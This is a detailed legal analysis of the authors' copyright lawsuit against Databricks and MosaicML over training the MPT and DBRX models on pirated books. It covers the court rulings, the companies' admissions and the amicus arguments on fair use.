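On 27 June 2025, two days after the Meta ruling, the five Mosaic authors amended their complaint to accuse Databricks of training DBRX on their books. They alleged this "on information and belief", meaning that they suspected it but could not yet show it. Breyer dismissed the claim on 19 August 2025 as too general. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML’s partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025) called this a major win for the companies. But the claims over the MPT models survived, and Breyer told the authors that they could try again on DBRX if discovery gave them facts to allege rather than conclusions.

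### The second amended complaint

By November the authors believed they had those facts. The companies had been handing over documents since July, and the authors' lawyers had questioned eight witnesses under oath. O'Nan, Nazemian, Keene, Makkai and Reynolds asked for permission to amend again in their *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025). They wanted to update the definition of the class and add three claims:

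- direct infringement by Databricks, for using their books to develop its language models;
- contributory infringement by both companies, which means knowingly helping someone else to infringe;
- inducement by both companies, which means encouraging someone else to infringe.

Most of the evidence is redacted in the public copy of the motion, but the dates are visible. The internal messages and documents run from August 2023, the month after Databricks bought MosaicML, to 10 March 2024, two days after the first authors sued. The new allegations concern what Databricks' own staff did after the purchase, whereas in the original complaints the plaintiffs had struggled to hold Databricks responsible for MosaicML's earlier copying.

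The claims about helping others infringe seem to concern the MosaicML platform, which customers use to train their own models. According to the authors, the companies marketed it to people with little expertise and offered to provide the training data. These claims became harder to win in 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a company isn't liable merely for providing a service to the public while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. A company that supplied customers with pirated books would be doing more than that, so the claims depend heavily on what the redacted passages describe.

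The companies opposed both the amendment and the authors' request for more time. Breyer granted the extra time on New Year's Eve, postponing the deadline for the last summary judgment briefs by a month and a half to 24 August 2026, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He allowed the amendment in January, the blog reported in *Judge Breyer grants leave to amend to file Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

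### The April ruling on early development

The companies then asked Breyer to dismiss the DBRX claim again and to strike every mention of it from the complaint. Law360's *Judge Will Consider MosaicML Dismissal Motion On The Briefs* (2026) reported in March that he had cancelled the hearing and would decide from the written arguments. He ruled for the authors on 21 April in *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

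The authors now alleged that Databricks had copied their books while it was developing DBRX. They no longer alleged that the books were in the model's final training data. The public version of the order omits the details, but there is a clue in the companies' later answer to the complaint, which discusses ablation studies. In these studies, engineers test how much one component contributes to a model. They might train two small models on the same web pages, add the books to only one of them, and compare how well each answers questions. If the books barely help, the engineers leave them out of the final model's training data, but they have still copied every book to run the test.

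Databricks and MosaicML argued that this kind of copying was too remote from DBRX to support a claim about it. The authors replied that it was still copying, whatever the stage of development. Breyer agreed with the authors and gave his reasons in four pages.

1. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether they plausibly make the defendant liable.
2. Direct infringement requires the violation of at least one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which in this case means that Databricks copied a protected work.
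3. The authors alleged such copying and tied it to DBRX. Breyer had found some of the same employee statements insufficient in 2025, but thought they supported the claim when read alongside the new, more direct ones.
4. How remote the copying was from the finished model is a question of evidence, which a judge can't settle at this stage. Breyer added that the companies "may ultimately prevail on this issue."

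The reasoning follows from copyright law, which protects against copying whether or not a developer releases a model trained on the copies. If other judges agree, a company won't be able to escape a lawsuit just by showing that it tested a pirated dataset and then dropped it. It could still win on fair use, which Breyer did not consider in April. Testing whether books improve a model is arguably a research purpose, different from reading them. But Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library, which included books the company had decided not to train on.

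Breyer had previously dismissed only the DBRX claim, and in April he was judging the authors' allegations, not their evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) misreported both points, saying that he had dismissed the suit and that the authors had sufficient evidence.

### What the companies admitted in May

Databricks and MosaicML answered the new complaint on 11 May 2026. An answer goes through a complaint paragraph by paragraph, admitting or denying each allegation, and whatever a defendant admits needs no further proof. The companies admitted that:

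- MosaicML downloaded RedPajama-Books and Books3 and kept copies in cloud storage, including with Amazon Web Services.
- It trained the three MPT models on those datasets in the way its own documentation had described.
- The companies neither asked the authors for permission nor paid them.
- Databricks took on MosaicML's assets and liabilities after the purchase and integrated the company into its own business.
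- Books from the last hundred years may be high-quality training data, depending on what a model is for.

Whether Databricks controlled MosaicML in the spring of 2023 matters less given the admission about liabilities, because Databricks would probably have to pay for any infringement by MosaicML anyway. The admission about the quality of books supports the authors' view that their work was valuable to the business, but it also gives the companies a reason for the copying.

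The companies denied infringing anyone's copyright and denied that the models were meant to imitate protected expression. They also denied that MosaicML distributed datasets to its customers, although they admitted streaming "certain training data from cloud storage". Streaming feeds data to a training program as it runs, so the customer does not have to download the whole collection first. If the data included pirated books, Breyer may have to decide whether streaming them to a customer amounts to distributing them.

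In several answers about Databricks, the public text omits what the company admits to doing but includes the claim that it was fair use. Fair use is a defence to copying, so Databricks appears to accept that it made some copies of its own. In one paragraph the companies admit to certain activities but deny that these "were part of DBRX development". Breyer left that question open in April, and it could go to a jury even if he decides everything about the MPT models himself.

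The companies listed fourteen defences and demanded a jury trial. Besides claiming fair use, they argued that some authors might not own valid, registered copyrights, that the case could not proceed as a class action, and that any infringement was innocent. Innocent infringement would still leave them liable, but it could reduce statutory damages, sums set by law that an author can claim without proving a financial loss.

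### The companies' motion

Both sides then asked for summary judgment. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Mosaic was the fourth copyright suit over generative AI to reach this stage, after the Meta case and two against Anthropic. The companies' motion is docket entry 321. The authors' motion is entry 324, with a corrected version at entry 379, and their opposition to the companies' motion is entry 403.

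Two amicus briefs of 27 August quote these papers and cite them by page. One is by CCIA, A.I. Progress and NetChoice. The other is *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF and the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress. The quotations and page references outline each side's argument but give little of its evidence. Both briefs support the companies, so they present the authors' arguments as an opponent would.

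The companies' motion begins by describing MosaicML's business. MosaicML set out to make training cheaper, and it released the MPT models free, with their code and weights, for developers and researchers rather than consumers. The motion also covers MosaicML's work on models for very long texts. CCIA and its partners say lawyers and doctors use such models to review case files and medical records. This puts StoryWriter in a better light than MosaicML's 2023 advertising, which presented it as a model for reading and writing fiction. The motion emphasizes free research tools and leaves out MosaicML's commercial reason for giving the models away.

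On the purpose of the copying, the companies quote the authors' own testimony that novels exist to entertain, provoke thought and immerse the reader. They contrast this with training, which turns text into statistical parameters. Chhabria drew nearly the same contrast in the Meta case, but it fits StoryWriter less well than the other two MPT models, because its stories would also be meant to entertain.

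The motion then cites decisions that allowed intermediate copying. These cases matter because MosaicML admits making full copies of the books, both when it downloaded them and when it stored them. The cases will help the companies less if Breyer assesses each copy separately, as Alsup did.

### The authors' motion and opposition

The authors asked for partial summary judgment, a ruling on some of the issues while others wait. According to EFF and Chamber of Progress, their main argument is that a transformative purpose does not excuse a company that failed to license or lawfully acquire every copy in its training data. The authors cite Alsup's ruling in the Anthropic case as support.

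This choice is practical because MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3 without asking permission, so the authors can make the argument without proving what the models produce or how many sales they lost. The weak point is the precedent. EFF and Chamber of Progress point out that Alsup doubted that copying from a pirate site could ever be fair use, but expressly declined to decide the case on that rule. The companies could also argue that Anthropic's permanent library was different, since MosaicML downloaded its datasets for training and used them within weeks.

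In their opposition to the companies' motion, the authors make a wider case. Its main points, in the order of the cited pages, are these:

1. **Source of the copies.** The authors appear to argue that the origin of the books matters whether or not the companies acted in good faith. They need this distinction because the Supreme Court has doubted that good faith belongs in fair use at all. EFF and Chamber of Progress think the authors are bringing good faith back under another name.
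2. **Purpose of training.** The authors rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince. As CCIA and its partners describe the argument, a use is not transformative if the resulting technology can produce works in the same general category as the originals, unless the copier has an independent justification.
3. **Market harm.** The authors say that the models "could replace Plaintiffs as writers" and produce "an unmitigated flood" of competing books. They argue that this counts as harm even if the new books are not substantially similar to theirs.
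4. **Human authorship.** They describe the purpose of copyright as preserving "the incentive for human creation". They cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 appeals court decision that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.
5. **Licensing.** They suggest that AI developers should license the material they train on.

Across their motion and opposition, the plaintiffs adopt Alsup's view of pirated books and Chhabria's view of competition, the most favourable combination available to them. Their licensing argument is weaker because both judges refused to count lost licensing fees for AI training as market harm.

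The Mosaic authors give about five pages to market harm, which the authors suing Meta had barely argued, and their lawyers have filed a notice about a disputed study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues on AI-written prose. The Mosaic authors still have to connect a flood of AI-written books to these defendants. The MPT models date from 2023 and DBRX from 2024, and anyone who wants to mass-produce novels in 2026 can choose from many better models. The authors' best reply is probably that the fourth fair use factor also covers what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1994. Under that test, they might not need to trace any lost sales to StoryWriter.

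### The disputed experts

Breyer also has to rule on motions to exclude two expert witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. A federal judge can exclude an expert's opinion that doesn't rest on reliable methods. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) lists both motions but not what either expert was to testify about.

One expert dispute concerns memorisation. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026) that the companies had challenged a proposed witness for asking ChatGPT whether an AI model had memorised works and then repeating its answers. The companies argued that language models' limitations made this an inadequate basis for expert testimony. Mealey's does not name the witness, though the subject would suit a technical expert.

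That objection is an awkward one for companies that build language models to make, but it is reasonable. ChatGPT may have no access to the model's weights, in which case its answer about what they contain would be little more than a guess. A better test is to prompt the model itself and compare its output with the books, as the experts did in the Meta case. If the authors have no other evidence of memorisation and Breyer excludes this witness, they will find it hard to argue that readers could get their books from the MPT models.

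PayAuthors reports that Breyer will consider the experts, the summary judgment motions and nine requests to file amicus briefs at the same hearing, which has since moved to 18 December.

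## 27 August 2026: the three groups file, and argue from the purpose of copyright

CCIA, NetChoice and A.I. Progress represent many of the largest technology companies, including several that authors and publishers have sued for training AI on copyrighted work. Those companies' lawyers would cite a third ruling from the Northern District of California in favour of training.

### The groups and their members

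CCIA is an international trade association of technology and communications firms. In a brief filed in the Federal Trade Commission's suit against Amazon, CCIA (2023) said it had promoted open markets, systems and networks for more than 50 years and that its members employed over 1.6 million people.

NetChoice is an American association of online businesses that favours light regulation and regularly sues states over their internet laws. Its *About Us* mentions a challenge to a Maryland digital tax and cases it brought with CCIA against Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. In a sworn declaration, Cleland (2026), NetChoice's general counsel, listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix and Snap as members, along with companies not known for developing language models, such as Airbnb and Etsy.

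A.I. Progress has a narrower membership of AI developers. In a letter to the White House science office, AI Progress (2025) named eight members: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. Finnegan, the law firm that advises the coalition, lists the same members in *Copyright counseling for AI innovators*. Neither Databricks nor MosaicML is among them.

In the same letter, the coalition urged policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. It also opposed laws requiring developers to disclose their training data. Such a law would probably lead to more suits like the one brought by the Mosaic authors, who relied on MosaicML's published list of sources.

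At least seven of the eight members have faced copyright suits over AI. Meta and Anthropic were the defendants in the two 2025 fair use rulings. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and all three argued summary judgment in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists a suit by the biographer Kai Bird and other writers against Microsoft, and one by Disney and Universal against Midjourney. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, lists Google and Cohere among the companies confronting the issue.

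A.I. Progress is easy to confuse with Chamber of Progress, a separate technology industry coalition that joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in a different brief filed the same day. CCIA works with both. Chamber of Progress joined CCIA and NetChoice in the 2023 Amazon brief and was CCIA's partner in a case about AI coding tools.

### The April brief for Anthropic and related filings

The groups attached the Mosaic brief to a request for permission to file it. Eric Tuttle and Paul Harold of the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati represented them. The brief's 15 pages of argument have three headings: copyright exists to promote progress, training is a transformative use, and market dilution is not the kind of harm that counts.

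The same lawyers had used the same three headings, word for word, in a brief the three groups filed on 27 April 2026 (CCIA, 2026). That brief supported Anthropic in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a suit over song lyrics before Judge Eumi Lee of the same court. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the music publishers said that Anthropic had copied 499 of their works, both in training Claude and in its output.

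Long passages of the two briefs are identical. In the first argument, the lawyers mostly replaced lyrics with books and songwriters with writers, and they repeated the quotation from Alsup that they had misapplied in April. But some of the changes are substantial.

| | April, for Anthropic | August, for Databricks and MosaicML |
|---|---|---|
| What models help people do | Create new expression | Create new expression, answer factual questions, detect fraud, assist people with disabilities |
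| Main examples | Claude helping to plan a Mars rover's route; Google DeepMind's work on proteins and mathematics; an OpenAI-powered app for visually impaired people | MosaicML's free models; research that depends on open models; review of legal and medical records |
| Works that people make with AI | "Remain subject to" copyright | "Remain eligible for" copyright |
| Authors whose books were never used in training | One hypothetical author of a children's book about the zoo | "Millions of authors" with the same grievance |

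The longer list of uses helps the companies because a tool for creating new expression may share a novel's purpose, while a tool for answering questions or detecting fraud plainly does not. The change from "subject to" to "eligible for" is a sensible correction, since using AI does not automatically give a person copyright in the result.

The new examples also suit the defendants better. In April the groups promoted the products of three A.I. Progress members, citing the companies' own websites. In August they relied on the defendants' summary judgment motion to describe MosaicML's free releases and its work on long texts. They did not mention StoryWriter, MosaicML's model for fiction.

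CCIA has filed other briefs on AI and copyright. In August 2025 it joined TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association in asking the Ninth Circuit to reconsider Alsup's decision to let authors sue Anthropic as a class. CCIA (2025) argued that the decision threatened the growth of the whole AI industry. The brief was about whether the authors could sue together, not whether training was lawful.

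CCIA and Chamber of Progress had more success in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about AI coding tools trained on public code. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids removing or altering information such as an author's name or licence terms. The Ninth Circuit held in September 2026 that the plaintiffs had to allege that someone had removed or altered this information in a copy of an existing work. Showing that an AI tool wrote similar code without the information was not enough.

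CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) exaggerates the result in its subtitle, which says the court "saves AI training". The ruling depended on how the court read section 1202(b), and CCIA acknowledges in the article that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability. The Mosaic plaintiffs are suing over the copying of their books, so the decision does not resolve their main claim.

### Authors' rewards as a means to an end

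The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for limited times to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". To the framers, "Science" meant knowledge in general. CCIA and its partners read the clause to mean that copyright exists to benefit the public, and that paying authors is one way to do that. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, called copyright's exclusive rights "a means to an end" in the group's announcement of the brief.

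The groups support this reading mainly with three Supreme Court decisions.

- *Twentieth Century Music Corp. v. Aiken* (1975) concerned a restaurant owner who played the radio to customers. The groups quote the Court as saying that copyright's immediate effect is a fair return for the author, while its ultimate aim is to stimulate creativity for the general public good. They add that courts should follow this aim when new technology makes the statute's wording ambiguous.
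- *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) was a dispute over listings copied from a telephone directory. The groups cite it because the Court rejected the idea that hard work by itself earns copyright protection.
- *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) allowed people to record television programmes at home and watch them later. The groups quote a passage saying that copyright owners have never had complete control over every possible use of their work.

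They conclude from these cases that fair use helps copyright achieve its purpose and should not be treated as a minor exception. They say judges should apply fair use when strict enforcement would hold back a valuable new technology. Their example is *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy software code for its Android phones.

The quotations from *Aiken* are fair, but they also support the authors' case. According to the quoted passage, copyright stimulates creativity "by this incentive", meaning the author's fair return. If AI training reduced that return so much that fewer people wrote books, it could harm the public as well as the authors.

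The groups also quote a 1948 Supreme Court remark that the copyright owner's reward is a "secondary consideration". They do not mention that the Court said in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that this description understates the connection between authors' rewards and progress, although they cite *Eldred* elsewhere in the brief. The publishers' brief for the authors cites *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), in which the Court explained that personal gain encourages individual effort, which benefits the public.

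*Aiken*'s advice about ambiguous wording is only partly relevant. The wording of the right to make copies isn't ambiguous when a company has admitted downloading and storing whole books. Fair use is much more open-ended, so Breyer can reasonably consider the purpose of copyright when he applies that doctrine.

EFF and Chamber of Progress take a different lesson from *Sony*, arguing that judges should be careful about expanding copyright in response to new technology and should leave major changes to Congress. This objection is stronger against the authors' theory of market dilution, which would extend the kinds of harm courts consider, than against their complaint about copying whole books.

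### AI models as tools

The authors argue that AI training doesn't serve the purpose of copyright because the text a model produces has no human author. The groups answer that people create the work, using the model as a tool. They say a person decides what to ask for, judges the result and edits it, much as a photographer uses a camera or a musician uses recording software. Their example is writers who draft and polish their books with a model.

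They compare generative AI to photography, citing *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). A printing company had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that photography was too mechanical to involve authorship. The Supreme Court upheld the photographer's copyright, relying on creative choices such as the pose, lighting and costume.

The groups cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which an appeals court in Washington refused to let Stephen Thaler register a work with a machine as its only author. They point out that the same court said the human authorship rule does not prevent protection for works that people make with AI. They also argue that *Thaler* is about who owns a model's output, while the Mosaic case is about the books used in training.

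They are right about *Thaler*, but the same objection applies to their own use of *Burrow-Giles*. That case was also about authorship and did not address whether someone could copy existing works to develop a new tool. The photographer won against a company that had copied his work without permission.

The comparison with a camera fits some uses of a model better than others. A novelist who rewrites a model's draft sentence by sentence is clearly an author. Someone who types "write a romance set in a lighthouse" and publishes the result unchanged has contributed little beyond an idea, which copyright does not protect. MosaicML's demonstration of StoryWriter was closer to the second case, because its staff supplied *The Great Gatsby* and the model wrote the epilogue.

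Mixed works can nevertheless qualify for protection. EFF and Chamber of Progress cite an April 2026 news report that the Copyright Office had registered 6,000 works made by people with AI. That figure undermines any claim that human creativity ends when someone uses a model, but it doesn't show how many AI-written books involve much human work, which is more relevant to the authors' fear of a flood of cheap competitors.

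The groups add that developers and users are also people who respond to economic incentives, and that developers invest heavily in training. But under *Feist*, effort alone does not earn copyright protection, and it is hard to see why it should excuse copying. The investment matters if the resulting tool benefits the public enough to justify the copying, which is a question of fair use.

### The incentive for human creation

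The Mosaic authors see preserving the incentive for human creation as the "fundamental purpose" of copyright. A novel that can take years to write can be copied in seconds. If writers had no exclusive rights, a competitor could sell their books without paying for the work of writing them, and fewer people could afford to write.

The authors apply this reasoning to AI by quoting Chhabria's warning that training could "undermine the incentive for human beings to create things the old-fashioned way". A developer would benefit from existing novels, then offer a tool that made it harder for the novelists to earn money from their next books. The groups reply that the authors are defending "a particular method of human authorship", and that copyright should not favour people who write without AI.

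That reply addresses a weak version of the authors' argument. The authors can argue that copyright protects the income of the people whose books made the model useful, whatever tools those people or their competitors use. They do not have to show that writing without AI is better. If the models greatly reduced that income, people would have less incentive to write, even if many new books also had human authors.

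In a related argument, News/Media Alliance, one of the three associations behind the publishers' brief, says that Congress chose exclusive rights, market licensing and voluntary exchange to encourage people to create and distribute works. On this view, a court that lets developers copy for free in the name of progress replaces the method Congress chose. But Congress wrote fair use into the same statute, so its method sometimes allows unpaid copying.

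In the Association of American Publishers' *Book, News, and Journal Publishers File Amicus Brief*, the publishers also say that AI companies themselves need licensing. They fear that without payment people will create less, and developers will be left with training data full of low-quality AI-generated text. This is plausible but speculative. Even at a dollar per book, licensing all of Books3 would have nearly doubled the roughly $200,000 cost of training MPT-7B, and each author would have received almost nothing. Whether training weakens the incentive to write therefore probably depends more on lost book sales than on fees from developers of MosaicML's size.

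### Photocopiers and video recorders

The groups argue that copyright owners have a long record of wrongly predicting disaster from new technology. They say this happened with "nearly every major technological disruption" in the creative industries, but give two main examples.

The first is photocopying. In *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1973), a publisher of medical journals sued over copying by government medical libraries and lost. The groups say that publishers worried photocopiers would destroy their market, but that the publishing industry grew alongside the machines.

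That is true, but it does not show that unrestricted photocopying was harmless. The publishers' brief cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which a federal appeals court held that Texaco's systematic photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use. Photocopying and publishing therefore grew together under rules that permitted some copying and restricted the rest, and their history offers no clear evidence of what would have happened if publishers had lost every dispute.

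The second example is the video recorder. Film and television companies said it would ruin them, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Sony*, and home video became one of Hollywood's most profitable businesses. However, the studios made that money partly by selling films on cassette, and copyright still stopped other companies from selling copies. Sony also didn't need to copy the studios' films to build its machines, whereas MosaicML admits copying the authors' books to train its models.

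The groups leave out the counterexample of file sharing. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Napster in 2001, but American recorded-music revenue still roughly halved in the 15 years after the service appeared in 1999. File sharing wasn't the only cause, but the record companies had good reason to worry. The industry's later recovery depended on licensed streaming services, which paid for music.

Photocopiers and video recorders also could only reproduce existing works, so people still needed authors and studios to create new stories and films. The Mosaic authors fear a machine that supplies the new works itself.

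EFF and Chamber of Progress draw a closer comparison with portrait painters, who feared the camera because it could produce the same kind of picture much faster. They say photography instead led to a revival of portrait painting and let artists sell reproductions of their work. Painters of miniature portraits did far worse, because a cheap photograph served much the same purpose. A new technology can therefore ruin people who made their living from the old one, even if it benefits the public and art in general.

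This history gives Breyer good reason to distrust predictions of ruin made without evidence, but it is not evidence about novels and language models. The groups cite no figures on book sales, authors' incomes or the number of people writing.

### Whether a purpose can decide the case

The groups respond to the authors that encouraging human authorship "is not the test for fair use". That is correct, but promoting progress isn't the test either. The purpose of copyright can only help a judge interpret and weigh the four factors.

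The aim of making works widely available would, by itself, justify piracy. A site that gave away every new novel would immediately increase public access, but it would take sales from authors and probably lead people to write fewer novels later. Copyright accepts less access now in exchange for more new works, and fair use allows exceptions when that exchange makes little sense. Whether AI training is such an exception depends on facts about the use and its effects.

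The authors' purpose has the same weakness. Almost any unpaid use could slightly reduce an author's income, so a rule against weakening incentives would leave little room for fair use. Quotation, parody and searchable collections of books would be harder to defend. The groups are right that Congress accepted some loss to authors when it included fair use in the statute.

Suppose that language models add 5,000 novels a year to the market, and that 200 novelists stop writing because they can no longer earn enough. Readers have more books to choose from, but have lost whatever those 200 people would have written. *Aiken* gives a judge no method for comparing that gain with that loss. The comparison would depend on how good the new novels were, how many readers wanted them and how much human work went into them.

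The two 2025 rulings also suggest that general statements of purpose rarely decide a case. Chhabria wrote that copyright is meant above all to preserve the incentive for people to create. Alsup wrote that the law is meant to advance original works and does not protect authors from competition. Although they described copyright's purpose in nearly opposite ways, both judges found that training on the books at issue was fair use.

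Their disagreement did affect how they treated market harm. If Breyer accepts the groups' account of copyright's purpose, he will have a reason to follow Alsup in ignoring competition from new, non-infringing books, even if the Mosaic authors have better evidence of such competition than the authors who sued Meta.

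## The brief's second argument: training is a transformative use

The second argument concerns the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the copying. The three groups call AI training "among the most clearly transformative uses" courts have ever considered. A finding that a use is transformative has often decided cases. In a brief against Meta, the Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents individual creators and organisations in the creative industries, cited a study of fair use rulings from 2006 to 2010 in which the defendant won every time the court found the use transformative.

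### The argument in steps

CCIA and its partners do not number their premises, but the argument runs like this:

1. The first factor depends mainly on whether the copying had a new purpose, which would make it transformative.
2. Novelists write for readers, to entertain them or make them think.
3. A developer who trains a model on a novel does not read it, enjoy it or pass it on. The training program measures how words relate to one another across a huge collection of text.
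4. That purpose differs from the novelist's, so training is transformative.
5. The first factor therefore favours the developer, even if the developer is a business.

The third step is accurate about the training program but covers only part of what the developer does. A developer copies a novel to get the statistics, uses the statistics to build a model, and builds the model so people can produce text with it. A judge who looks only at the statistics will find a purpose unlike any novel's, but after also considering the text people produce, the judge may find a similar purpose or a very different one, depending on the model.

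When the groups compare training with novels, they consider only the statistics. But when they describe the benefits of training, they include what people do with the finished models, such as detecting fraud. They can't consistently count those uses and leave out writing fiction. The Copyright Alliance made a similar objection in the Meta case, arguing that courts look at the ultimate purpose of copying. In a dispute over image search, for example, the judges considered why the search engine displayed small pictures, not why it shrank them.

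The groups also point out that a company wanting to supply the same novels on demand would build a database, which is far simpler and cheaper than a neural network. This is a good response to the charge that MosaicML set out to redistribute books, but it does not address the authors' complaint about new novels, which a database cannot write.

### A parody and a phone platform

The modern test for transformative use comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" that kept the opening line and bass riff but replaced most of the romantic lyrics with crude jokes. The publisher had refused permission. The Supreme Court held that a commercial parody could be fair use, and that this one had a transformative purpose because it commented on the original. It sent the case back to the lower courts to consider how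 much of the music the group had taken and whether the song harmed the market for other rap versions.

The groups take from *Campbell* the definition of transformative use and the principle that commercialism and other factors matter less as a use becomes more transformative. Neither applies only to parody. But the Court's explanation of why a parody may borrow helps the authors suing MosaicML. A parody has to imitate its target to be understood. The Court said a work with no critical bearing on the original has a weaker claim to fair use, especially if the copier only wanted to avoid the work of creating something fresh. The Association of American Publishers and its partners quote this passage against MosaicML, whose models do not comment on the novels.

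*Google v. Oracle* (2021) helps the groups more because Google wasn't commenting on what it copied either. Oracle owned Java, a widely used software platform. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, the labels programmers use to call up ready-made functions, and wrote its own code for the functions themselves. Programmers who knew Java could then write Android apps without learning new commands. The Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use, partly because Google had built a new platform for smartphones.

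The groups conclude that copying to build a new tool can be transformative even when the copier is a business. They could have added that an overlap in function does not rule out a transformative purpose, since the Court acknowledged that the labels did much the same job in Android as in Java.

The Copyright Alliance disputes nearly all of these comparisons in a brief it announced on 29 October in *In re OpenAI*, a set of consolidated suits in New York (Copyright Alliance, 2026). It argues that earlier fair use rulings may be instructive but do not dictate the result in a new case. It distinguishes *Google v. Oracle*, Google Books, the image search cases and the reverse engineering cases, and cites a September 2026 appeals court ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Judge Sidney Stein approved 56 amicus briefs in *In re OpenAI* on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the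 OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

The organisation's 2025 brief makes the same case against *Google v. Oracle* in detail. The Supreme Court described the declaring code as functional and further from the core of copyright than most programs, and it contrasted computer programs with books and films. Novels are at that core, so the difference is serious. Google also took about 0.4% of the Java code at issue, while MosaicML took whole books.

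But the Copyright Alliance goes too far in claiming that *Google v. Oracle* applies only to the specific kind of code in that case. Two years after the decision, the Supreme Court used it to explain transformative purpose in a case about a photograph.

### Book search and image search

The groups' other precedents are closer to AI training in that the defendants used machines to copy large numbers of complete works. The table compares what those defendants' users received with what MosaicML's users received.

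| Case or model | What the developer copied | What users received |
|---|---|---|
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) | Photographs from websites | Thumbnails that helped them find the originals |
| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Photographs from websites | Thumbnails in Google's image search |
| *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) | More than ten million library volumes | Page numbers for a search term; full text for readers with print disabilities |
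| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | More than 20 million library books | Short snippets and charts of word frequency |
| MPT-7B and MPT-30B | Books, web pages, code and other text | New text of many kinds |
| StoryWriter | The same sources as MPT-7B, plus more fiction | New text, especially stories |

In all four cases, an appeals court found the search tool transformative. In *Kelly*, the court reasoned that a photographer made his pictures for people to look at, while the search engine used thumbnails to help people find images. In *Perfect 10*, the same court said a search engine turns a picture into a pointer to a source of information.

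The book cases follow similar reasoning. Google showed only snippets of about an eighth of a page, and the plaintiffs recovered no more than 16% of any book's text after weeks of determined searching. Google's word-frequency tool could show when a phrase became popular, but it could not be used to read a book.

CCIA and its partners call AI training "the natural technological evolution" of these uses. The cases do show that a company can copy millions of complete works and still have a transformative purpose. Only *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* bind Breyer, because they come from the Ninth Circuit. The two book cases come from the Second Circuit in New York.

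The groups misdescribe one of the four cases, *HathiTrust*. They write that the court found both the search function and access for readers with print disabilities transformative. The court held that giving those readers the full text was not transformative, because they would use the books as their authors intended, by reading them, but it found the access fair for other reasons.

The mistake matters because the groups cite help for people with disabilities as evidence that AI training is transformative, but a use can benefit the public greatly and still have the same purpose as the original work.

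The Copyright Alliance's main objection to relying on the search cases is that those search tools gave people information about a work and led them to it. In the Meta case, it contrasted this with a model that lets users produce the same kind of work. The publishers' brief in the Mosaic case similarly argues that defendants in the earlier cases copied works to analyse them, for example to detect plagiarism, or to help people find them, but that none used creative writing to generate more of it.

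This distinction is convincing, and the right-hand column of the table illustrates it. A reader who wants a novel can't substitute a list of page numbers, but might accept a new story. The distinction doesn't mean that AI training fails the first factor. The search cases leave that question open because none of those courts had to consider a tool that could write.

The Copyright Alliance also argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* has "significantly undermined" the earlier cases. Lower courts can indeed no longer treat a transformative use as automatically fair, because they must weigh how transformative it is against commercialism and other considerations. But the Court cited the Google Books decision with approval, and Breyer still has to follow *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* unless they clearly conflict with *Warhol*.

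### The dispute over *Warhol*

Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist, Andy Warhol, use one of the pictures once as the basis for an illustration. Warhol made a series of portraits from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine company Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put a different portrait from the series on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

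The Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith on the first factor, the only one before it. The foundation had argued that Warhol gave the picture a new meaning. The Court looked instead at the specific use in dispute, the licence to Condé Nast, and found that the portrait and the photograph had substantially the same purpose in that use, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. It expressed no view on whether Warhol infringed Goldsmith's copyright by making the series.

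According to the groups, the Mosaic authors apply this reasoning to any model that can produce works in the same general category as their books, unless the company has an independent justification. The groups reply that the photograph and the portrait had the same use, whereas people read novels but cannot read a model's statistical parameters.

The authors' rule, as the groups report it, is too broad. Android and Java were both platforms for running software, and the Supreme Court still found Google's copying transformative. A general-purpose model can write a story on request, but that does not make writing novels its purpose.

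But the groups read *Warhol* too narrowly. They themselves quote its test, "substantially the same purpose", and the publishers note that two works can share a purpose without being perfect substitutes. The comparison with parameters is also incomplete, because users care about what a model writes rather than the billions of numbers inside it.

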